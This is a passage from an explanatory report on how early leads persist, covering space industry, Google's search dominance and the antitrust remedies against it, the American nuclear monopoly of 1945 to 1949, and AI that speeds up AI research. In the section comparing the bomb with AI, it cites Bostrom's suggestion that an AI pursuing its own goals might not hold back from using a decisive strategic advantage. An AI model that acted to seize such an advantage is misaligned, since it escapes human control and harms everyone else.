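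The leader could try to remove the threat by stopping competitors' rockets. The United States plans a missile defence system, Golden Dome, with interceptors in orbit that would shoot down missiles soon after launch. These could presumably also hit rockets carrying satellites. But each interceptor passes over a given launch site only briefly, so the system would need a great many, and the interceptors would be targets too. Using them against peaceful launches would be an act of war against countries with nuclear weapons. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it.

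Distance would eventually favour the defender, because an attack on industry in the asteroid belt would take months to arrive, and the owner could see it coming and respond with whatever it had built there. A lead in space therefore looks easiest to undo while its bases are small and close to Earth, and hardest once they can supply themselves.

### A small delay and a large share

Christiano set space aside in his discussion of strategy-stealing because starting decades earlier would hardly change the total resources available. If the resources within reach shrank steadily to zero over ten billion years, as the universe expands and stars burn out, a 30-year delay would lose about three billionths of them.

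In the model where space industry doubles every year, however, the same 30 years allow 30 doublings. A leader that started with 60 units against the others' 40 would be more than a billion times larger than them by the time they began. The wait reduces the total negligibly but raises the leader's share from 60% to almost 100%. Christiano compared humanity starting now with humanity starting later, so the question of shares did not arise.

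Shares could still change beyond the solar system. A follower whose ships were 0.1% faster would overtake a 30-year lead after about 30,000 years, well before either could cross the galaxy. But once the leader's ships travel at very nearly the speed of light, no follower can go significantly faster, and the leader reaches every star 30 years before anyone else. The value of this lead depends on whether arriving first confers ownership and whether a 30-year-old settlement can defend itself against newcomers.

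Countries could spend decades negotiating how to divide the resources of space and together lose almost nothing, so humanity as a whole has a good reason to settle the division before anyone starts. But a single country loses little by waiting only if its competitors wait too. Parrack and Davidson think that considerations like these could shape a grand bargain between the United States and China even if no space race happens. The United States has the most to offer in such a bargain because it has most of the launch capacity, but its need for a bargain shrinks as its lead grows.

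## Users, data and habit in search engines and chat assistants

A company can't own its users the way it owns a power site, but the company that reaches them first often keeps them. Google has about 90% of the world's web searches, according to Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*. OpenAI, which released the ChatGPT assistant in November 2022, reportedly had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. People often put such leads down to "network effects", but they use the phrase for four different things:

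1. Users value other users. A messaging app is useless to someone whose friends all use another one.
2. The product learns from users' data. A search engine that records which result people click can show it higher up for the next person.
3. Switching takes time or money. Someone who changes email provider has to move old messages and tell everyone the new address.
4. One product is the default, which a phone or browser uses unless its owner changes the setting.

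If people use a product because their friends do, a late competitor has to persuade groups of friends to move together. If the incumbent's advantage is its data, the competitor has to get hold of data too. It has to make moving easier if switching is difficult, and become the default itself if users stay with whatever is already set up.

### When more data stops helping

*Data-enabled learning, network effects and competitive advantage* (Hagiu and Wright, 2020) models competition between firms that improve their products by learning from customers. How long a lead in data lasts depends partly on the learning curve, meaning how much a product improves as data accumulate.

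Suppose that data from each million users make a product worth 10 cents a month more to every customer, up to a limit of 20 million users. The leader has 100 million users, so its data are worth $2 a month to each customer. A follower with 5 million users can offer only 50 cents' worth, and has to charge $1.50 less to compete. If it gains 5 million users a month, the gap shrinks to $1, then 50 cents, then nothing. The discounts cost the follower $25 million over three months.

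If the curve never flattened, the leader's data would be worth $10 a month to each customer. A follower with 20 million users would still need to charge $8 less, which would cost it $160 million a month.

A leader's advantage from data also depends on whom the data help. In across-user learning, one customer's data improve the product for everyone, as clicks do in search. In within-user learning, the product adapts to each customer separately, as a phone keyboard learns the words its owner types. With within-user learning, a follower has no handicap in competing for people who are new to both products. But the leader's existing customers are reluctant to switch because they would have to teach the follower's product from scratch.

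Hagiu and Wright, in *Data-enabled learning*, argue that learning from data doesn't always create a network effect, and that when it does, it usually locks customers in less than an ordinary network effect would. If a product improves only in later versions, today's buyers have no reason to care how many other people buy it. If it improves while they are using it, they benefit when others join. But one person can switch search engines and immediately get whatever quality the competitor offers, whereas one person who leaves a messaging app loses touch with their friends there.

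### Paying people to try Bing

Allcott and colleagues ran a field experiment in 2024 to find out why people stay with Google. They recruited American desktop users, who installed a browser extension that recorded their searches, and analysed the 1,461 who kept it for two months. At the start, 96% of participants did most of their searching on Google. The researchers randomly assigned Google users to four groups:

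| Group | What the researchers did | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Explained how to change bookmarks | No change in search engines |
| Active choice | Asked people to pick a default and helped them set it | 1.2% moved to Bing |
| Switch bonus | Paid people to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose again | Bing's share reached 31% for $1, 64% for $10 and 74% for $25; 33% of those who switched for $10 kept Bing |
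| Default change | Paid $10 to switch for two days, then left people alone | 81% accepted; among those who accepted, Bing's share was 60% after two weeks and 46% after two months |

Almost nobody chose to leave Google when the researchers only made it easy to switch. But among people who kept Bing after being paid to use it for two weeks, 66% said it was better than they had expected. In the group whose default was changed to Bing, 38% of those who stayed said they preferred it, while 42% had forgotten to switch back or found it too much trouble.

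To separate these causes, the researchers used a model in which the long-run share of the search engine that is not the default is

share = (1 − φ) × S(q − c).

Here φ is the fraction of users who never reconsider their default, q is how much better or worse users believe the alternative to be, c is the cost of switching, and S is the fraction of attentive users who would choose the alternative. The estimate for c was less than a cent per fortnight, but the estimate for φ was 34%. So even an engine that every attentive user preferred would win at most 66% of the people who started with a different default.

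In the researchers' simulations, removing switching costs, inattention and mistaken beliefs about quality would raise Bing's share from 11% to 24%, leaving Google with about three quarters of the market. A screen asking new Chrome users to choose a search engine would add only 1.3 percentage points to Bing's share. Making Bing the default everywhere would add 39 points, but would leave users worse off by an average of $73 a year, because many strongly prefer Google and wouldn't get round to switching back. Starting everyone on Bing and asking them to choose later would cut Google's share by 15 points and leave users about as well off as before.

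Much of Google's lead therefore comes from people preferring it, and some comes from their never having tried another search engine. The experiment covered only desktop computers, and switching may be harder on phones. Its participants take online surveys for money, so a $10 payment may influence them more than it would most people. One of the researchers has consulted for Google on litigation, three used to work at Microsoft Research, and Microsoft supplied the Bing data.

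### How much search data improve results

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025), in *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, worked with Cliqz, a small German search engine, in April 2020. They drew 5,000 searches, from very common to very rare, and had Cliqz answer each one using the same algorithm but 12 different amounts of its past data. If ten people had clicked a page after a particular search, the engine would count five clicks with half its data, one with a tenth, and none with a hundredth. People rated a sample of the results, along with results from Google and Bing, without knowing which engine had produced them.

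The search engine Cliqz needed only about 20% of its data to reach its best results on common searches, and those results were about as good as Google's. On rare searches, which made up 74% of the traffic, its results were much worse than Google's and were still improving when it used all its data. Klein and colleagues could not tell whether Cliqz would have matched Google if it had had Google's data. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

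Allcott and colleagues found a smaller benefit for Bing. They followed 43,991 new search terms for a year and measured how often people clicked the top result as searches accumulated. The click rate rose by the same amount each time the number of searches doubled. They estimated that Google's data would raise Bing's rate from 23.5% to 24.8%, though they consider this part of their work more speculative than the rest. If Google had 16 times as much data as Bing, each of the four doublings would add about a third of a percentage point.

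These findings are compatible, because Bing already has far more data than Cliqz had. A small newcomer probably gains a lot from the leader's data, while an established competitor probably gains much less. Better results also may not win many users. The browser extension reversed the order of Bing's results for some participants, who then rated Bing lower. Bing's share among them fell by an estimated 3.4 percentage points, but the true fall could plausibly have been zero or 9 points.

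Klein and colleagues also describe a theory in which a lack of data discourages challengers from the start. A leader with more data can improve its product more cheaply, so if a challenger invests heavily in a better one, the leader can quickly copy it and regain its lead. Investors who foresee this won't fund the challenger, much as cheap Chinese supply keeps them from funding new refineries. Without that competition, the leader also has less reason to innovate.

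### A court order to share

Many companies can use the same data at once, so a government can make a leader share its data without taking them away, which it couldn't do with power sites. An American court has ordered Google to share data. The US government sued Google in 2020, and in 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) gives the winning side's account of Judge Mehta's findings. Google paid phone and browser makers to make its search engine the default, under contracts that covered half of the search market. This deprived competitors of searches they could have learned from and brought Google more advertising income, which helped it pay for the next round of contracts. Apple alone received $20 billion in 2022. Mehta found that the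 payments also discouraged Apple from launching its own search engine, which it had the capacity to build.

In September 2025 Mehta decided what Google must share with "qualified competitors", which have to meet security and privacy standards and show that they plan to compete. AI companies can qualify. They will get:

- a single copy of certain data from Google's index, the database of web pages that it searches
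- some of the data on users' searches that Google uses to improve its results
- Google's search results and text advertisements to show on their own pages, for five years.

Under the antitrust order against Google, a competitor can use Google's results for at most 40% of its searches in the first year. The limit falls after that, which pushes the competitor to build its own index. For six years, the order also bans exclusive contracts for Google's search engine, Chrome browser and Gemini assistant, according to MediaPost's *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Seeks To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*.

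Mehta refused to make Google sell Chrome. He let it keep paying to be the default, as long as its partners can change their choice every year, because he feared that banning the payments would hurt phone and browser makers. The government is appealing. The states that joined the lawsuit say Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). Google is also appealing, and argues that it won its default contracts by competing fairly.

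Opening Google's data to competitors has been slow. Mehta issued his final order in December 2025. In May 2026 he refused to suspend parts of it during the appeals because any sharing was still months away (MLex, *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit*, 2026). At the end of October he was worried about delays in the preparations (Koenig, *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays*, 2026). The appeals court will hear arguments in January 2027, more than six years after the government sued (Perlman, *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments*, 2026).

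The experiments suggest that data sharing will help small entrants more than Bing, and that it won't do much about defaults or people who have never tried an alternative. Klein and colleagues think sharing is necessary for more competition but probably not enough. Hagiu and Wright warn that data-sharing rules can hurt customers. For example, a firm that has to share what it learns might gain less from each new user, and so have less reason to attract users with low prices.

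### Chat assistants

Chat assistants have weak network effects, since one person's assistant works just as well if their friends use a different one. People can also use several at once, so a count of weekly users overstates how firmly a company holds them. Using several search engines is uncommon. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, only 6.6% of users did more than a tenth of their searches on an engine that wasn't their default. But people can easily put the same question to two assistants and see how good the alternative is.

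Among OpenAI's competitors, Google can offer Gemini to people who already use its browser and phone software, and Meta can put its assistant into WhatsApp and Instagram. Anthropic has no comparable products where it could make Claude the default. If a third of assistant users never reconsider their first choice, as in search, defaults could matter more than small differences in quality.

Memory features, which let an assistant use what it learned in earlier conversations, are a form of within-user learning. Suppose an assistant's memory eventually saves its user 10 minutes a day, and a new assistant would take 60 days to reach that level at a steady rate. The user would lose about five hours by switching. If the new assistant's better model saves an extra 2 minutes a day, the user needs 150 days to recover that time. But the median leader on Epoch AI's capabilities index has kept first place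 for only about seven weeks, long enough to save a little over an hour and a half. A user who expects the lead to keep changing may sensibly stay with their current assistant, even when a competitor has the better model.

Agents, meaning assistants that carry out tasks on their own, could make switching assistants harder, because users have to give a new one access to their email, files and payments and learn how far to trust it. A company has to do the same for its databases, and also retrain staff and repeat security checks. But a user may be able to have the old assistant write down what it remembers and give that to the new one. Agents might also do much of the work of moving a company's systems, which would make switching easier.

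OpenAI had an early lead in users, but competitors have repeatedly matched or passed its models in capability. If users' conversations help train better models, the benefit has been too small, or has spread to competitors too quickly, to keep them behind.

A lead in users doesn't guarantee a lead in revenue, because customers pay very different amounts. If 5% of 1.2 billion users paid $20 a month, they would bring in $14.4 billion a year. Two million professionals would bring in the same if their employers paid $600 a month for each of them. Anthropic released Claude after ChatGPT, but by the second quarter of 2026 its revenue was about twice what it spent on computing.

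Revenue from an older product can also fund a company's late start. PPC Land (2026) reports that in August 2026 two technology policy specialists told the appeals court that AI cannot restrain Google's search monopoly, because the monopoly paid for Google's AI. Mehta, by contrast, saw AI companies as a potential threat to Google's dominance in search and thought they had more money to compete with than today's rival search engines.

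## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States was the only country with the atomic bomb from its first test on 16 July 1945 until the Soviet test on 29 August 1949. No court could make it share the bomb, whereas an American court could order Google to share its data. The American government kept most details of the weapon secret and tried to buy up the material that any competitor would need.

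That material was uranium, which a country needed to make either kind of bomb fuel. A bomb needs several kilograms of either uranium-235, which makes up less than 1% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate from the rest, or plutonium, which a nuclear reactor makes from uranium.

### Buying up the ore

General Leslie Groves ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs. According to the Nuclear Museum, he began with a secret survey of the world's uranium, and his staff went through tens of thousands of documents, most in foreign languages. The United States and Britain bought ore through a joint body, the Combined Development Trust, to supply their own programme and to keep uranium from other countries, especially the Soviet Union.

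Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*, a secret letter of December 1945, reported how much the countries in the Trust controlled:

| Kind of ore | Trust countries' share | Who had the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Output of countries already producing | 97% | not stated |
| Large lower-grade deposits, ready for early commercial use | 60% | Sweden |
| Large low-grade deposits, usable in ten years or more if cost did not matter | 35% | the Soviet Union and Argentina |

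The historian Michael Gordin writes in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that the Trust held 97% of the world's known uranium, but Groves's figure covers only countries already producing it. Groves wrote that total control was impossible. He thought the Soviet Union probably could not use its own ore "unless costs of production are completely disregarded".

The State Department's *Memorandum on Allocation by the British Members of the Combined Policy Committee* records that during the war all the uranium the Trust received went to the United States, leaving Britain no reserve for future use.

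### Why Groves expected twenty years

In September 1945 Groves thought the Soviet Union would need seven to ten years to build an atomic bomb at a normal peacetime pace. By November he was telling the Senate that it would need 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy.

He had asked American industrialists what they thought, according to the historian Vince Houghton (2014) in *(W)Archives*. The chemical company DuPont had built the American plutonium plant and, earlier, an ammonia plant in Moscow. One of its senior officials recalled that Soviet mechanics had let machinery pound itself to death, and said the Soviets would not live long enough to copy the American plant, even with exact plans. DuPont's president guessed they would need at least four or five years. An executive at Union Carbide thought the Soviets would need ten years to copy its plant for separating uranium-235, half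 of that just to develop the fine barriers inside it.

In a magazine article in June 1948, Groves wrote that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade even if the United States had sent them every blueprint in 1945. He added that the blueprints for the uranium plants alone would weigh more than 230 tons.

Others expected a Soviet bomb sooner, as Gordin's survey of the forecasts shows:

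| Who | When they made the forecast | When they expected a Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
| CIA | September 1948 | mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |

These forecasts of the first Soviet bomb were all too late, and the people with the most secret information tended to be furthest out. Groves, unlike most other forecasters, knew how much uranium the Trust held, which may have made him overconfident. Three weeks after the Soviet test, American intelligence analysts still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a first Soviet bomb, according to Burr's *Intelligence and the Detection of the First Soviet Nuclear Test, September 1949*. President Truman announced the test three days later.

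### How the Soviet Union caught up

The Soviet Union had begun work on a bomb before the American monopoly started in 1945. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, who wrote a history of the Soviet project, says the country already had a strong community of physicists. In 1940 and 1941 two of them worked out that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium-235. In October 1941 a spy in London sent Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible, and Stalin approved a small project the next year. But it was still mostly laboratory work in May 1945, when its leaders asked for only 400 more people.

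The bombing of Hiroshima proved that the weapon worked. Two weeks later Stalin made a Soviet bomb the state's highest priority, and in January 1946 he told the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, to spare no expense. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about 200,000 of them mining uranium in Eastern Europe, mainly in East Germany.

Uranium ore was the most worrying shortage. In April 1945 the Soviet Union's uranium mines in Central Asia had 565 workers, and donkeys carried the ore along mountain paths, according to Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*. In Germany that spring, Soviet specialists found about 100 tons of uranium compounds left unused by the German nuclear programme. Groves's letter put the smallest practical stock for a whole atomic project at roughly this amount. Kurchatov estimated that the German uranium saved a year in building his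 first experimental reactor.

In 1946 the Soviets discovered very large uranium deposits in the Erzgebirge, a mountain range in their zone of Germany. They found others in Central Asia and mined them with prison labour. Very few of the prisoners went free, even after completing their sentences, according to a 1995 review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books.

Uranium turned out not to be rare. Before the war people used it mainly as a yellow pigment, so few had looked for it. The Trust controlled most of the existing mines, but it could not stop a government from searching its own territory or territory its army occupied.

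### How much time the spies saved

The best-known Soviet spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, with a British team. In June 1945 he gave the Soviets a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and they based their first bomb on it. They also had the Smyth Report, the American government's published account of the project, to help them choose between methods.

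Estimates of how much time spies saved the Soviet bomb project are fairly consistent. In November 1950 the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission said that Fuchs had saved the Soviets one to two years, according to a newspaper report from the time, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (Papers Past). *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy for the American Congress, credited four spies, including Fuchs, with saving at least 18 months. History Today's *Catching Fuchs* cites a more recent estimate of six months to two years for Fuchs alone. Holloway thinks that stolen secrets saved months or even years, according to the Carnegie Corporation (1995). Nobody can check these figures against a Soviet project without spies, and historians identified another Manhattan Project spy as late as 2019, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth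 Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019).

A stolen bomb design brings the first test forward only if design work would otherwise have delayed it. If designing a bomb takes three years and making the plutonium takes four, and separate teams do both at once, a free design saves no time. The Soviet project was somewhat like this, because the reactor that produced its plutonium did not start until June 1948, three years after Fuchs described the bomb.

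Fuchs probably saved the Soviets time by warning them that some plutonium atoms split spontaneously. This rules out the simplest kind of bomb, so designers have to squeeze the plutonium with explosives instead. Holloway says the problem was completely new to the Soviet physicists. Without the warning, they might have discovered it after their reactor was running, and only then begun work on the harder design.

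The hydrogen bomb provides a rough comparison, because the information Fuchs supplied about it turned out to be misleading. The United States tested a full-scale device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one that worked on similar principles in November 1955. The Soviets were therefore three years behind without useful spying, compared with four years for the atomic bomb, when spies helped them a great deal. By the 1950s, however, they already had the mines, reactors and trained people.

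If spies saved the Soviet Union between six months and two years, it would have tested its first bomb between early 1950 and the summer of 1951 without them, close to what Szilard, Bethe and Seitz had predicted. Groves's forecast of November 1945 was at least 11 years too long, and spying accounts for at most two of those years. Gordin attributes much of the rest to Stalin, who could strip factories from Central and Eastern Europe and force an impoverished country to put the bomb first. Nobody has worked out how many years each cause saved, and the savings can't be added together because the German uranium and the stolen secrets may have shortened some of the same delays.

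Copying was still no faster than inventing. The Soviets took four years from Stalin's order to build a bomb. The Manhattan Project took about three and a half, and Gordin says no country has beaten that time since. Britain did not test its own bomb until 1952, although its scientists had worked on the American one.

### Why the United States did not keep its monopoly

During its nuclear monopoly, the United States had too few bombs to dictate terms, with at most a few dozen in 1946 and 1947. Holloway describes a later study from the Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, which concluded that even the 1,000 or so bombs the Americans had in 1953 would not have won a war against the Soviet Union. By 1957 they had perhaps 5,000 weapons, including hydrogen bombs, and could have turned the Soviet Union into a radioactive desert, but by then the Soviets had hydrogen bombs too.

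Stalin also refused to act as if the bomb frightened him. He did not expect a war soon, since the Americans were sending their soldiers home. He also believed that giving way would invite more pressure. In 1946 he told a journalist that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves. He was sometimes deliberately aggressive, as when he blockaded West Berlin in 1948.

The main attempt at an agreement was the Baruch Plan, which the United States presented to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would control uranium mines and nuclear plants everywhere, and no country could veto punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs once these controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted countries to ban and destroy the weapons first. The order mattered because a country that stopped its research under the American plan would not know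 how to make a bomb, while American scientists would still know how after the United States disarmed. Stalin suspected that the plan was meant to make the monopoly permanent, and Holloway believes he would have rejected it even if it had kept the veto.

Some people thought the United States should use force while it could. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued for threatening the Soviet Union with war if it would not accept international control, and the mathematician John von Neumann favoured striking first. The American government refused. NSC 68, a strategy report the government commissioned partly in response to the Soviet test, gave the reasons in April 1950: atomic attacks alone would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, the Soviet army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.

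The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union, so it knew little about the project that it would have had to destroy. It also overestimated how long its monopoly would last, which gave it less reason to use it quickly. According to Raymond Franck's foreword to Shamberg's study, American strategy assumed that the country would have to restrain Soviet expansion for about 15 years and would hold a nuclear monopoly for most of that time.

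### Comparing the bomb with AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom uses the American nuclear monopoly to ask what the first group to build a far more capable AI would do with a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks the United States may have had such an advantage, or been able to get one. It could have stopped every other country from building bombs, either by force or by bargaining for a strong world government. He suggests that people hold back partly because they are uncertain, disagree among themselves and dislike large gambles, and that an AI pursuing its own goals might not hold back.

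The Sarov study gives some reason to doubt that the United States ever had an advantage of that size. Bostrom's point about restraint also changes if every AI faithfully serves its owner, because the owner's scruples, if any, would remain. But AI could remove some of the practical obstacles that held the Americans back. An owner with capable AI might not need to persuade tired soldiers to fight, and might be able to locate a competitor's plants.

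The philosopher Toby Ord (2022) divides building an atomic bomb into steps and grades them by difficulty. Almost any major power could have managed the easy steps in less than a year, while the extreme ones took many years of worldwide research or the largest industrial project ever undertaken. A similar grading of AI would probably put training methods, which competitors have matched within months, near the easy end and EUV lithography near the extreme end.

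Software is far easier to steal than a plutonium plant. A spy who copied the weights of a frontier model would have the finished product rather than a description of it, and could run it immediately given enough chips. Chips would then be the scarce input, as uranium was for the Soviets, and this scarcity may protect the leader better than uranium's did. The Soviets found uranium by prospecting, but China cannot acquire the skill to make EUV machines that way.

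An atomic bomb does not speed up research on the next one, so the Americans' four-year head start did not in itself make them faster. AI can help its developers build better AI, so a leader in AI might widen its lead over four years.

The leaders in AI are companies, whereas the bomb belonged to one government that had no customers for it. The companies have to sell access to their models to pay for the next ones, which also lets competitors study the models. The gaps between them are also much smaller than the gap between the United States and the Soviet Union was. Gordin adds that companies now keep the secrets that make forecasting difficult, as governments did in the 1940s, and that nobody can yet say exactly what the technology being forecast will be.

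The Americans could have gained control through the bomb only by threatening to use it, and they were reluctant to do so. A company with better AI cannot threaten war, but it has less need to, because it can gain market share by selling to its competitors' customers, and hardly anyone would find that repugnant.

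## A head start in AI that improves AI

AI can help build its own successor, unlike the atomic bomb, so a short lead might grow even if every competitor works equally well. AI researchers call this recursive self-improvement, a term they use for anything from AI that helps with research to AI that develops its successors with no people involved.

### Four months that hold sixteen

Suppose a follower is four months behind a leader, about as far as the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in early 2026. Then the leader's AI becomes good enough to speed up its research fourfold. The follower reaches the same point four months later, and its research speeds up by the same factor. By then the leader has made sixteen months of progress at the pace either company kept without AI's help. Both companies now move at the same speed, so the gap stays at sixteen months of progress at the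 old pace.

The follower still does everything four months after the leader, but its model is now as far behind as a model sixteen months older used to be. If research later sped up to sixteen times its original pace, the same four-month lag would equal 64 months of progress at the original pace.

This assumes that each company learns only from its own work. The table shows the gap a year after the leader speeds up, under four assumptions about the follower.

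| What happens to the follower | Gap in old months | Lag on the calendar |
|---|---|---|
| It speeds up in month four, when it reaches the same point | 16 | 4 months |
| The same, but in month six it learns everything the leader knew two months earlier | 8 | 2 months |
| It rents the leader's AI and speeds up on the same day | 4 | 1 month |
| It never speeds up | 40 | 10 months |

The leak only halves the gap because the stolen knowledge is already two months old. Renting the leader's AI helps the follower more. The follower is still behind by four months of work at the old pace, but at the new pace that work takes only one month. The last row could describe a follower without enough chips to run thousands of AI researchers. Because renting out its best research AI shrinks the gap, a leader that wants its lead to grow has a reason to keep that AI to itself, although it then loses the income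 from selling it.

### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, asked whether one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI improved gradually. Many people thought not. With many companies and countries improving together, trading and stealing ideas, nobody seemed likely to outpace all the others combined. Kokotajlo accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's expectation that AI would resemble the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. He still thought there was at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to gain such an advantage. His argument ran roughly as follows:

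1. Since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead in technology has often been enough to defeat the rest of the world. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, for example.
2. If progress is 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months should be worth as much.
3. Technology projects are often that far ahead of their nearest competitors.
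4. The leader can keep its lead by hoarding ideas. Every project can use the public ideas plus its own secret ones, so the project with the most secrets has the most to work with, even though the rest of the world discovers more.
5. Leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research, because people and institutions would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years.

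Christiano objected to the fourth step, arguing that a project needs chips, energy and data from the rest of the economy and benefits from trading for other companies' private innovations. He expected projects that traded to progress much faster than one that used its inventions only in-house. Kokotajlo replied that a government could tax the booming economy to fund a secret project. Another commenter pointed out that companies can sell the use of an innovation without revealing it, as Google does with its search engine.

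Kokotajlo later found a different mistake, which he said none of the commenters had caught. He had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, the leader's lead in ideas grows but its lead in time stays the same, just as identical cars accelerating onto a motorway a few seconds apart get farther apart but stay the same number of seconds apart. If instead 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, which also speeds up the follower, the lead in ideas grows slightly but the follower needs much less time to cover it. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period of acceleration would be almost as hard as stretching one to 30 years had been in the twentieth century.

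Kokotajlo withdrew the argument but still thought that a short lead could be enough. He expected that a company making 30% of the important progress at the start of a transition lasting several years would probably gain a decisive advantage. A commenter suggested that the advantage might depend on the gap in ideas rather than in time, and Kokotajlo agreed that this might be a better model. On that view, renting the leader's AI doesn't bring a follower any closer, because the follower is still behind by four months of progress at the old pace.

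### When better software speeds up research

In the example, research sped up once and then kept a steady pace. In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined whether research could keep accelerating on a fixed number of chips, a scenario they call a software intelligence explosion. If AI did all the research, better software would let the same chips do the work of more AI researchers, who would improve the software further. But each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

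Which effect is stronger depends on the returns to research effort. As Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), the returns are 1 if doubling the number of researchers doubles the software's efficiency, and 2 if it quadruples it. When AI does all the research, each doubling of efficiency also doubles the number of researchers. Progress therefore speeds up if the returns are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1.

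The next table compares a leader with a follower who takes the same path a year later. In every row, the leader's software doubles in efficiency in the first year. The table assumes that, at a given level of software, twice as many AI researchers make improvements twice as fast.

| Returns | Leader's efficiency after three years | Leader's multiple of the follower's efficiency after one year | After two years | After three years |
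|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68 times the start | 2 | 2.9 | 12 |
| 1 | 8 times | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

A one-year lead becomes a huge gap with returns of 2, but with returns of 0.5 the leader's advantage shrinks even without theft. Growth in the top row would become infinite after 41 months, so no real company could sustain it for long.

Eth and Davidson studied how past software improved as research effort grew. They found that better software alone had not made further discoveries come fast enough to sustain an acceleration, but thought the returns could be high enough if AI supplied the researchers. Ho and Whitfill are less confident, because the work so far has relied on flawed data and models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates the returns at about 1, since the efficiency of AI software and the effort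 spent on improving it have both roughly tripled each year. A return of 1 is the threshold for a sustained acceleration, so a small error either way would change the answer.

### What could slow the leader down

Researchers need chips to test their ideas. According to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 10% of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. If AI designs ten times as many experiments but the company has no more chips, most of them will have to wait. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how far extra researchers could make up for a shortage of computing, but their results were inconclusive.

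New methods may also need larger training runs to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that methods for basic training improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models and only 1.5-fold for small ones. A leader that automated its research but could not get more chips might invent methods it could not use. This favours whoever already has the most chips, which are still scarce.

Ideas also get harder to find. Industries from farming to semiconductors have needed more and more research to keep improving at the same rate. AI may find the easy improvements quickly and then slow down. Suppose a training run uses 100 units of computing, and AI can improve only the part that uses 50. Making that part ten times as efficient cuts the total to 55, and even eliminating it would only halve the total.

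Anthropic has met a similar limit. People there now review code more slowly than Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, so writing code faster would save little time.

Cunningham and colleagues add that progress might speed up only in work that computers can easily check, such as making code run faster. A leader could then get far ahead in software and mathematics without getting much better at other tasks. But a system that optimises well might discover a method that lets AI learn new tasks from very little data, which would extend the gains to other work.

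Competitors are automating their research too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If several companies reach the same level of automation within weeks of each other, as their recent models have, research could become several times faster without any of them pulling ahead of the others.

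### How much research AI does now

The clearest figures come from Anthropic, which published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The scale runs from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI works without people. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" work (AL4) if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90%, but none of the work was fully autonomous.

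Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how people and AI did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic therefore chose the records, designed the measure and used its own product to assign the ratings.

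The index does not measure speed. If the 26% of work that Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would go only about a third faster. Claude's help with the rest adds an unknown amount to that.

Several other figures relate to the speed of research, and most are also self-reported. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems and employs Tom Cunningham, surveyed technical workers in 2026.

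| Figure | Who reported it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers about 4 times as productive with Claude | Anthropic | Its staff's own estimates |
| Workers 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI | METR | Workers' own estimates |
| About 8 times as much code merged per engineer each day as in 2024 | Anthropic | Its own records |
| Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time | Anthropic | Its own comparison |

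People can misjudge how much AI helps them. Joel Becker and colleagues measured the work of experienced programmers in early 2025 and found that AI made them less productive. Lines of code are a poor measure of discovery, since a company can write eight times as much code without learning eight times as much.

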